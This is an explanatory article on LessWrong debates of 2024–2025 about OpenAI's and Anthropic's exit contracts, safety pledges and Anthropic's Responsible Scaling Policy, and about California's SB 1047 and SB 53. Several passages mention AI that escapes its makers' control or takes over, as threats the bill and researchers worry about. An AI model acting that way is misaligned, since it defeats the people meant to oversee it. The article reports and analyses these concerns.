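# LessWrong's arguments about AI companies, forecasts and regulation, 2024–2025

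## What is LessWrong, and what came out there about the OpenAI departures of 2024?

LessWrong is a public online discussion forum. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 as a place to write about clear thinking, and AI has since become its main subject. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the site under Oliver Habryka, who often comments there.

Members write under their own names or pseudonyms. They publish full posts or add short notes, called "quick takes" (formerly "shortform"), to a running thread of their own. Other members comment underneath, and each comment has a karma score for how much readers value it and a separate score for how much they agree with it. A reader can therefore downvote a comment as unhelpful while agreeing with it, and one reply in a 2024 thread about OpenAI opens with "downvote and agree". Members also vote once a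 year on which older posts have held up.

Research on keeping powerful AI under human control developed partly on the LessWrong forum. Many of its readers were hired by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Some of the companies' sharpest critics on the forum used to work for them, so a claim about either company has a fair chance of getting a reply from someone who worked there.

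Some terms recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. A non-disclosure agreement forbids the signer to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the signer to criticise a company, even based on public facts, and is "concealed" if the signer must also keep its existence secret. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is its published policy tying the development and release of stronger models to stronger safeguards.

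### "No comment"

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024 and announced it on LessWrong, briefly describing the work but giving no reason for leaving. When someone asked for a reason, Saunders wrote "No comment." Habryka then asked whether Saunders had signed a non-disclosure agreement when leaving, and said that silence would probably mean yes.

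Another commenter went further, arguing that the agreement must exist and must forbid people from revealing that it exists, because several former employees had gone quiet when asked the same question. Nobody on the thread had seen a contract, and not everyone was persuaded. Doubters suggested that the departures were perhaps ordinary office politics and that there was nothing to leak.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April, was more open. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and had refused to sign the exit papers. In a quick take, the user simeon_c suggested that funders might make up part of the loss. Kokotajlo replied that the forfeited equity had probably been worth at least 85% of the family's net worth. When a reader asked what that meant, Kokotajlo confirmed that the family had given up about $85 for every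 $15 it kept. Refusing to sign left Kokotajlo only partly free to speak, because the confidentiality terms from the first day of employment still applied.

One commenter assumed that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, the part an employee has not yet earned, since companies do not normally take back equity already earned. The commenter later added a correction saying that OpenAI's terms did allow this. Another participant wanted to bar people who had signed non-disclosure agreements from leading positions in AI safety. A user posting as Buck objected, having signed at least three with OpenAI, including one just to give a talk at its office. Buck worried instead about secret non-disparagement agreements, because people may take the signer's silence as approval.

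### The missing computing power

In mid-May, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o, the two leaders of Superalignment resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had voted six months earlier to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever expressed confidence in the company in his farewell, while the other leader, Jan Leike, did not explain his departure in his first message, which was "I resigned."

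The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* initially described the reasons as unclear, then added dated updates as news came in. On 17 May it quoted a long statement Leike had posted on Twitter. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

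That last complaint can be checked against OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of the team, which promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, drew on about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work, and all agreed that the team never got close to that amount. Its compute came out of the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five of the sources thought the problem had worsened after the fight over Altman's job, while one said it had existed since the team's first days. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

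The pledge was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and a large amount in the fourth year. The last reading would excuse giving the team little early on, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published better figures in a long investigation for The New Yorker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted its passage on Superalignment in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received 1–2% of the company's compute, and one researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The pledged and reported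 percentages have slightly different bases, because the pledge concerned the compute OpenAI owned in July 2023 and the total was growing. But if the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 stock, which is still below even the 5%-a-year reading of the pledge.

Commenters under the resignation post disagreed about why OpenAI had made the promise. One argued that Superalignment had been safety-washing, meant to make the company look cautious to outsiders. Another replied that a company seeking publicity would have spent the money on lobbying, since hardly any policymakers had heard of the team. This commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI had contained rival factions and the safety faction had lost. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests it was aimed at staff rather than outsiders.

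Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams and were doing similar work.

### How the contract kept people quiet

On 17 May, the day of Leike's statement, Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). The article gave the forum something it had lacked, an account from someone who had seen the exit agreement.

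It worked in stages, starting when someone joined. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which work like shares and for many people were worth more than their salary. The joining papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units. Lawyers normally use that phrase for a waiver of legal claims, so hardly anyone thought about it.

When employees left, they learned that the release banned them from criticising OpenAI for life and required them to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused to sign lost pay they had already earned, often millions of dollars, and those who signed risked losing the same money if they broke the terms. Whether or not they signed, former employees could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude them.

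The secrecy clause did the most to mislead outsiders. Signers could not criticise the company, and this clause also barred them from explaining why, so outsiders could not tell a signer with serious complaints from one with none.

Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Altman added that the team was already rewriting the exit papers and that anyone worried about an old agreement could get in touch. The claim that OpenAI had never taken back equity may well be true but mean little. A person close to OpenAI told Piper of no one before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, so the company had never had reason to carry out the threat.

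Within days, Piper published a second report with documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the provision. According to Business Insider, they included incorporation papers from 10 April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company sweeping powers over employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and took the blame for how long it had lasted. But he had also signed a termination letter, which Hasnain quotes from Piper's report, that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause, but it makes his denial hard to accept without further explanation. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, rejected the denial outright in a court declaration of April 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), accusing Altman of lying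 to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in company practices.

Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and would release them from non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. On those terms, Kokotajlo stood to keep his equity after all. In some letters, though, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release.

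### Who was still bound?

Around the end of May, the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out how many people the contract still covered. The title refers to the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website saying that the company has never received a secret government order for customer data. When an order arrives, the company removes the notice, and readers can guess why. The post instead listed former employees and asked everyone free of the contract to comment, so that readers would notice who stayed silent.

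The compilers estimated that over 500 people might have signed. Five had publicly reported being released, and according to a footnote, seven in all had said they were free of the terms. The compilers were most alarmed by where some of the others now worked. They named Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart, among others, and asked how anyone could evaluate or regulate a company while legally bound not to criticise it.

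Neither number is a count of people actually gagged. The 500 came from employment records, not contracts, and the method misfired on some of the most prominent names. Four of them came off the list after replies: three had never signed, and the fourth, Beth Barnes, had recently been released. The five is no better as a measure of who was free. One commenter, who had left in 2017, described receiving a release and then noticing that the secrecy clause still seemed to forbid mentioning it. This person wrote to OpenAI for permission to speak; others may simply have kept quiet. (The same commenter had never held equity. That helps to reconcile Kwon's date of 2019 with the post's claim that such agreements went back to at least 2017: the ban on criticism came first and the threat to equity later.)

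Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought the post was wrong about the contract. One clause forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. The post described this as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, including regulation, while Hilton took it to mean poaching those relationships. The wording supports Hilton's reading, since the clause lists relationships and never mentions the company's value. His objection was added to the post on 1 June. Hilton also doubted that officials had felt very constrained, because most of their jobs didn't involve disparaging companies and OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued over fair criticism. He still called the contract highly inappropriate.

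Barnes, who leads the AI evaluation group METR, had signed the agreement and said more bluntly that the clause had mattered little. It had never occurred to Barnes that OpenAI could claw back equity, or that the ban covered reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice suggested that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. In Barnes's experience, researchers held back criticism mostly for other reasons. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered what they had seen inside. Companies could also punish critics informally, for instance by becoming less willing to collaborate on research or by making life harder for a critic's friends on the staff.

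This is good evidence about two signers, but it does less to address the compilers' real worry, which was trust. One commenter wrote that an official might truthfully swear that the agreement had never influenced a decision, and outsiders would still be unwise to rely on that assurance, especially if the official was not allowed to disclose the agreement.

Piper gave the thread better information about who was still bound. About half a dozen former employees whom Piper already knew had been released, and many others had confirmed the same. Nothing suggested that OpenAI had picked the half dozen selectively. People who had left before 2019 did not reliably get a letter but could get a release by asking. The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, who included Sutskever and probably the founders of Anthropic. Anthropic's own exit contracts were the forum's next dispute of this kind.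 The compilers still found the silence of people in policy jobs strange.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter on the "right to warn". Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton signed by name. All four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement terms that cover risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

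Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called that last demand "obviously crazy", arguing that safety staff would decide for themselves what to leak and that product teams would stop including them in discussions. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless while offering few details. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed, said he had nothing to warn about but wanted the protection in place before anyone needed it.

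Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former Superalignment researcher, did give details in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same week, when he was also publishing his forecast "Situational Awareness". He said he had written a memo on OpenAI's weak protection against espionage, sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and received a warning from the personnel department for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking, citing a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. He said that the confidential parts had been removed and that the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. He also recalled being told that without the security memo he would have been warned instead of fired. This is his side of the story, and OpenAI has denied that the security concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, an employee had already lost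 his job for going to the board, which was the first recourse the letter's signatories were asking for.

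## What was Anthropic accused of, and how did its staff answer?

OpenAI's critics had a contract they could quote. The first big complaint against Anthropic was about a promise that nobody had in writing.

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family of AI models and described the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". This surprised LessWrong readers who thought the company had committed not to lead. They worried that when one company releases the best model yet, its rivals hurry to beat it, leaving everyone less time to make the next models safe. A cautious company could still build very strong models for its own safety research, as long as it waited to sell them until a rival had released something as good.

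### The promise nobody wrote down

The most important evidence came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given him the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern then described a long talk with Amodei in October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier, but release only second-best ones and let someone else move first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with that, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

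Amodei's public statements were looser. On a podcast in March 2023 he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", but also that safety work needed models reasonably close to the state of the art, so it is hard to say what release would have violated that position.

Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, did not remember any such promise. He said the early strategy was to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, and that the RSP later replaced this with something more definite. He attributed the story to an honest miscommunication and a "game of telephone". His memory is decent evidence that the promise was not common knowledge, because he had talked regularly with senior staff before joining. But garbled retelling cannot explain the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who both heard it from Amodei. They may have mistaken a plan for a promise,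 since Gwern called it a "policy". Amodei probably described such a policy in 2022, but it is less clear that he committed the company to it.

Anthropic told investors in a leaked pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". One critic concluded that Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. If two leading companies both hold improvements back, they can cut their prices or release those improvements and immediately ruin a newcomer that has spent $10 billion to compete with them. Anthropic could therefore remain second permanently, and the companies behind it still couldn't catch up.

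The critic found it hard to believe that investors would hand over billions on those terms. But investors have accepted odder ones, as someone pointed out in reply, clearly alluding to OpenAI, which told its backers to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Gwern's argument shows that both accounts could be true, but gives no reason to think that Amodei told either audience the whole story.

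Users could more easily check whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier at all. Anthropic's table compared Opus with the original GPT-4, by then a year old. The forum post announcing the release instead compared Opus with a GPT-4 version from November 2023, which scored higher on every test for which both had scores. Nobody had yet tested that version on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so Opus may have been ahead there. Another user tried 267 word puzzles from the New York Times game Connections, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Anthropic had noted in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4.

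On those figures, Opus was about level with a rival product already on sale. But one commenter came to believe over the following weeks that Opus had been a real advance. Another, in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, argued that competitors hurry more in response to a perceived lead than to an actual one. If so, the advertising breached the supposed policy even if the model did not.

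A commenter who otherwise defended Anthropic's public statements agreed that seeming not to race had helped the company among effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. An engineer who worries about racing would rather work for a company that seems to avoid it. Nobody measured the effect, and people dispute how much the company's staff knew. One participant had heard from an Anthropic employee that the idea was widespread in 2022, but Hubinger saw the employee's words and thought they referred only to the looser strategy.

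Anthropic could have corrected the impression with one public sentence. When one of its co-founders came to the forum that summer to discuss another matter, a reader asked him to confirm that the RSP had replaced the old policy, but his next comment did not address this. The factual question became moot as Anthropic presented one later Claude model after another as an advance. One commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but still judged its leaders either dishonest on the subject or negligently bad at predicting their own behavior.

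### Contracts again

The other accusation, about contracts, came from Habryka in a quick take in mid-2024, weeks after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements. He said he was confident, based on private information he could not share, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. He did not know of Anthropic threatening equity that people had already earned. He would not estimate how many had signed because he feared exposing his sources.

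Current staff replied that they had signed no such clause. One said they had just reread their contract to make sure, and another said they would refuse the clause if Anthropic ever proposed it. These denials were probably true, but they did little to answer the charge, because OpenAI's employees had also seen the clause only when they were leaving. A former employee gave better evidence, having left in June 2023 without being offered such a clause. This meant the clause was not required of everyone, but it did not disprove Habryka's actual claim.

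Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then answered from a new account. He wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He added that signers were free to disclose their agreements, and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on Twitter that this was the company's position.

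Habryka asked whether that last remark was a lie, since the terms he knew of explicitly forbade disclosure. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit" but thought McCandlish might not have known. Habryka had also asked McCandlish to clarify the remark, and McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". This was a grudging concession, and Habryka then asked for a plain admission on the record.

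Nanda also published the wording. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and both had to keep "the terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. He could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British employment law. He had received cash for signing and had no equity to lose. Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated other changes, but Nanda had not contested the secrecy. In hindsight he felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak. He asked for a release after Habryka's thread began, and Anthropic released him completely, which went further than McCandlish's exception for safety. Nanda was therefore still bound by the agreement, and unable to disclose it, when he signed the "right to warn" letter on 4 June asking AI companies to drop such terms.

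Once he was free to speak, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had little to disparage. His main worry was its willingness to push the frontier without a clear public position on doing so.

Anthropic's contracts were much milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic offered severance that departing employees could turn down, and did not threaten equity they had already earned. Severance usually goes to people who are dismissed or laid off, so Anthropic's terms probably reached fewer departing employees. One commenter defended the terms as ordinary practice, saying that their startup had received severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and that both contained a ban on disparagement and a secrecy clause. Companies want the ban because answering an angry former employee in public can expose them to a lawsuit, and they want secrecy because other departing employees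 might demand the same payment.

That is a fair account of the motive, but the law firm's clause was slightly weaker than Nanda's, since it covered the "terms and contents" of the letter and not its existence. Even if the motive was innocent, outsiders learned as little as they did under OpenAI's secrecy clause. Habryka thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as in OpenAI's case, and McCandlish had himself written that routine use of such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. Another commenter objected to the timing, because Anthropic had started changing its contracts in June, when people were discussing OpenAI's, and told the public only after Habryka did.

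McCandlish had also pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the RSP, and an employee described trying it. An internal link led to a two-page policy and an outside reporting platform, which people could use even after leaving the company. Reports went by default to McCandlish, or to the board through Daniela Amodei. A reader noted that anyone with a complaint about Dario Amodei might not want to send it to a member of his family. The employee agreed to suggest another board member as an option.

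Anthropic later disclosed its whistleblowing policy, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* covered in December 2025. Transformer said OpenAI's policy, published the year before, was general and offered few specific protections for people who use it. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to a campaign for the publication of these policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

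### "Untrustworthy" compared with what?

On 28 November 2025 Mikhail Samin gathered these episodes and many more into a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He accused its leaders of giving different people contradictory accounts of their plans, lobbying against regulation while claiming to want it (SB 1047 was his main example), and quietly weakening the RSP. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it should act as though AI might be very hard to control until it had good evidence otherwise. Samin noted that in July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control it. Samin also doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission, had much real power. He asked staff who worked on making the models more capable to consider stopping, or to press for stronger governance.

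The charges vary a lot in quality. Some are easy to check. Clark had publicly warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act, a bill on advanced AI, posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and its author, Alex Bores, publicly told Clark so. Other charges depend on sources Samin did not name, such as the reports that Anthropic had refused an employee's request to drop a non-disparagement clause and that Clark had urged Congressman Jay Obernolte to support a federal override of state AI laws. One reader replied that the report about Obernolte was impossible to judge without knowing what he already intended before Clark spoke to him. The argument about the trust depended on an investors' agreement that is not public.

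Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect them in one place. But he thought Samin was trying to lower trust in the company rather than to understand it. He asked whether Anthropic was supposed to be untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, with companies in general, or with people. In his view, a useful critic would name a standard, show where Anthropic fell short of it, and ask whether its leaders had deceived anyone or had changed their minds. He advised readers to treat the post as a set of links and to ignore most of the narrative.

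Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He did so because he was also criticising Samin's earlier attack on Red Queen Bio, a startup linked to OpenAI and founded by Ngo's friends. The shares gave him a real conflict of interest over Red Queen Bio but, if anything, a reason not to defend Anthropic, since an OpenAI shareholder gains little by defending a rival. Ngo did himself more harm by wondering whether Samin distrusted powerful institutions because he was Russian. Samin called this an attack on his ethnic origin, and Ngo added that he did not endorse giving the idea much weight.

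On the substance, Samin answered that a one-word verdict can be accurate even when its subject has many parts, and he asked for specific errors. Ngo picked out the claim that Anthropic was now "basically just as focused" on commercial products as OpenAI. This was a good choice, because the claim needs a measure of focus. Both companies sell products, but Samin had not compared their headcount, computing power or executives' time. The objection is weaker against the charges of broken commitments, which can be judged against Anthropic's own earlier statements. Another commenter suggested a standard from financial auditing, where a firm that loses its reputation for honesty can lose its business.

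Samin corrected some details. He had attributed to an Anthropic employee a quotation about staying near the front "but not at the actual front", and he deleted it after a reader pointed out that it was someone else's summary of a conversation from memory. He also agreed to fix a claim that only a LessWrong commenter had noticed one of the RSP changes, because a reporter had written about it on the day of the change.

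Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Anthropic's alignment team, was tired of these threads but replied anyway. He said he had private information that pointed "in very different directions" and knew some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before. In other cases he accepted the underlying fact but rejected the framing. He also said he had written down red lines that would make him resign if crossed. He said most people he talked to thought the world would be worse off without Anthropic, including employees of MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI. Someone from MIRI asked him to change that to "some" employees. His reply may all be true, but readers could not check it, and one complained that he was in effect asking for deference.

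Much of the thread then turned to whether Anthropic does more good than harm. That depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. If AI will probably be controllable, it is good to have a careful company among the leaders; if not, that company is speeding up a disaster. Samin had asked the narrower question of whether people should take Anthropic's assurances at face value, and the answer could be no even if the company does good on balance.

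### Who is an insider?

Ngo had asked for a small number of claims tested against a clear standard. Habryka had published something close to that earlier the same month, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which used the version of the RSP in force since May 2025 as its standard. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards required Anthropic to be highly protected against theft of its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The thieves it had to stop included "corporate espionage teams".

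Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably in breach because it runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit on those companies' machines. A senior executive at one of them could give a team physical access, he said, and a competent team could then probably extract the weights. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%.

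Two people at Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, wrote that ASL-3 protections covered every deployment, with no exceptions for cloud partners. Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was out of scope because the May update had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Clinton later pointed Habryka to the same update. The company's answer therefore depended more on who counts as an insider than on whether it could stop such a theft.

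Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of them with the relevant access. He estimated that including staff at the cloud companies would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of outsiders had authorised access, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported his reading. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the machines, which is a much weaker requirement than authorised access to the weights. Habryka's reading is more natural, since the policy lists "internal employees" and corporate spies separately. Karnofsky was not persuaded, but said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

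Habryka's larger grievance came out in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Habryka recalled that in almost every conversation he had about the policy, employees contrasted it with any vague promise about the frontier, saying that the RSP was the explicit commitment and he should hold them to it. Now Anthropic was changing that too. Habryka did not want the company to keep the old terms, however. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it.

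## Could a law or companies' own promises restrain AI development?

Anthropic could rewrite the RSP because it was the company's own policy. A law would have been harder to avoid, and in 2024 California came close to enacting one, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz thought the bill unusually important for a state bill because most of the companies that make the largest models have their headquarters in California.

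### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to very large models. The first version covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and any that performed as well as such a model would have in 2024. By July the threshold also included a training cost of more than $100 million.

California's AI bill dealt with extreme harms: mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did over $500 million in damage, and equally costly crimes by an AI acting on its own. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* says "It's just about nukes and hacking the power grid" in reply to people who thought the bill covered deepfakes or misinformation.

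Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol, with tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against those harms and enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to state when it would shut the model down. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance. The Attorney General could sue over an inadequate protocol even if the model had hurt nobody, and the possible remedies included deleting the model.

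Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about four hours on the bill and judged it good overall, provided the state enforced it sensibly. His view relied heavily on an exemption in the early text, which let a developer avoid most of the duties by showing that its model was not dangerous, or that it was weaker than one that had already qualified. Greenblatt expected the first models over the threshold to be harmless, so perhaps three companies would have to make an original safety argument and the others could cite theirs. Legislators later removed the exemption, which he thought raised costs without improving safety, though he still considered the bill probably worth passing. He would also have preferred the rules to cover only more dangerous models, since his main concern was AI that could kill over 100 million people or take over.

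Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* called the bill a good-faith effort with both loopholes and accidental overreach. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would not need a licence.

A reader of Mowshowitz's earlier post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, pointed out that someone can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests, such as one for a model rocket's ignition controller. To catch this, a model would have to infer the purpose behind a series of requests. Such a model would be much harder to build and might be uncompetitive. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to any safeguard against misuse, including voluntary ones.

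The same reader thought the bill would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and modify. Greenblatt called this a misconception, because developers could still release an open model unless they found that it had dangerous abilities. He conceded that the bill would in effect ban the open release of dangerous models, and accepted this because nobody can recall a model after releasing it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported a related complaint from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development, that the bill required a way to shut models down but did not explain how that would work for open ones.

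### Penalties before or after the harm

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It mainly objected to allowing lawsuits before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that an agency with no experience of building AI models could easily demand the wrong things.

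Under Anthropic's plan, developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. The state could sue before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer shared the blame, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts do not treat laptop makers this way when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, but argued that a developer can train an AI to avoid destructive behaviour, while a laptop maker has no way to prevent such use.

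The company therefore saw no need for the Frontier Model Division. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, an end to identity checks on large cloud-computing customers, and whistleblower protections that covered only false statements and breaches of the protocol.

A LessWrong member went through the requests one by one and agreed with several. To the member, a section on uniform pricing looked like a favour to one of the bill's sponsors, and extending the whistleblower rules to contractors would cost a lot for little benefit. The member thought the identity checks could be dropped if federal rules really duplicated them and did not depend on an executive order that the next president could repeal. Abolishing the division also made sense to the member if the courts would handle enforcement.

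The reviewer was less happy about moving enforcement to the courts. Suing early was the bill's main way to prevent a catastrophe, but it could also let the government impose pointless costs. Judges would be harder for the industry to capture than an agency, but they would know nothing about AI. Anthropic had called fully reproducible tests impractical, and the reviewer doubted that a company could run its tests reliably if it couldn't write them down precisely. The original bill also let employees warn the Attorney General about a dangerous model when their employer had broken no law, and Anthropic's version would have removed that protection. The reviewer had expected different changes from a company trying to avert an irreversible disaster, but was still unsure whether the original bill would do more good than harm.

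A commenter made the best argument against relying on liability. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful. If its model does $400 billion of damage, it can still lose only $5 billion, just over 1% of the total. The commenter preferred the approach used for nuclear power stations, whose operators pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance, if insurers could price the risk accurately. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes partly answers the commenter's objection, but it would help only if the state noticed the danger in time, and Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency most likely to notice it.

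In August the committee adopted many of the requests. It removed the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, although the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. The committee kept the identity checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. Developers would also need private audits, under rules from California's Government Operations Agency. In a letter of 21 August from Anthropic (2024), Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

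One commenter was very happy with this letter and thought the worry about overeager enforcement was fair, but suspected that commercial interests had kept Anthropic from a full endorsement. Others noticed that Amodei discussed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not AI that escapes its makers' control. Anthropic had mentioned destructive autonomous AI in July.

The timing was harder to defend. Amodei wrote that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. A reader of the July letter had already pointed out that the state would then need a few more years to build an agency. Someone else suggested that Anthropic might think only federal agencies could handle such a threat, but Amodei had told Newsom that Congress would probably not act in time.

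### The veto and SB 53

By then the bill was fairly modest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported it, but wrote that it did "remarkably little" given the ferocity of the debate (*In Support of SB 1047*). Both houses passed it by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be equally dangerous. Supporters found this explanation hard to believe, because opponents had mostly complained that the bill might burden small developers, and Newsom did not propose a stricter bill.

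Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law and has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it or face fines. They must also publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model. SB 53 kept the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers, which is more than Anthropic had wanted in July 2024. Companies have 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had asked for. The law drops the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the clause linking liability to the quality of a protocol.

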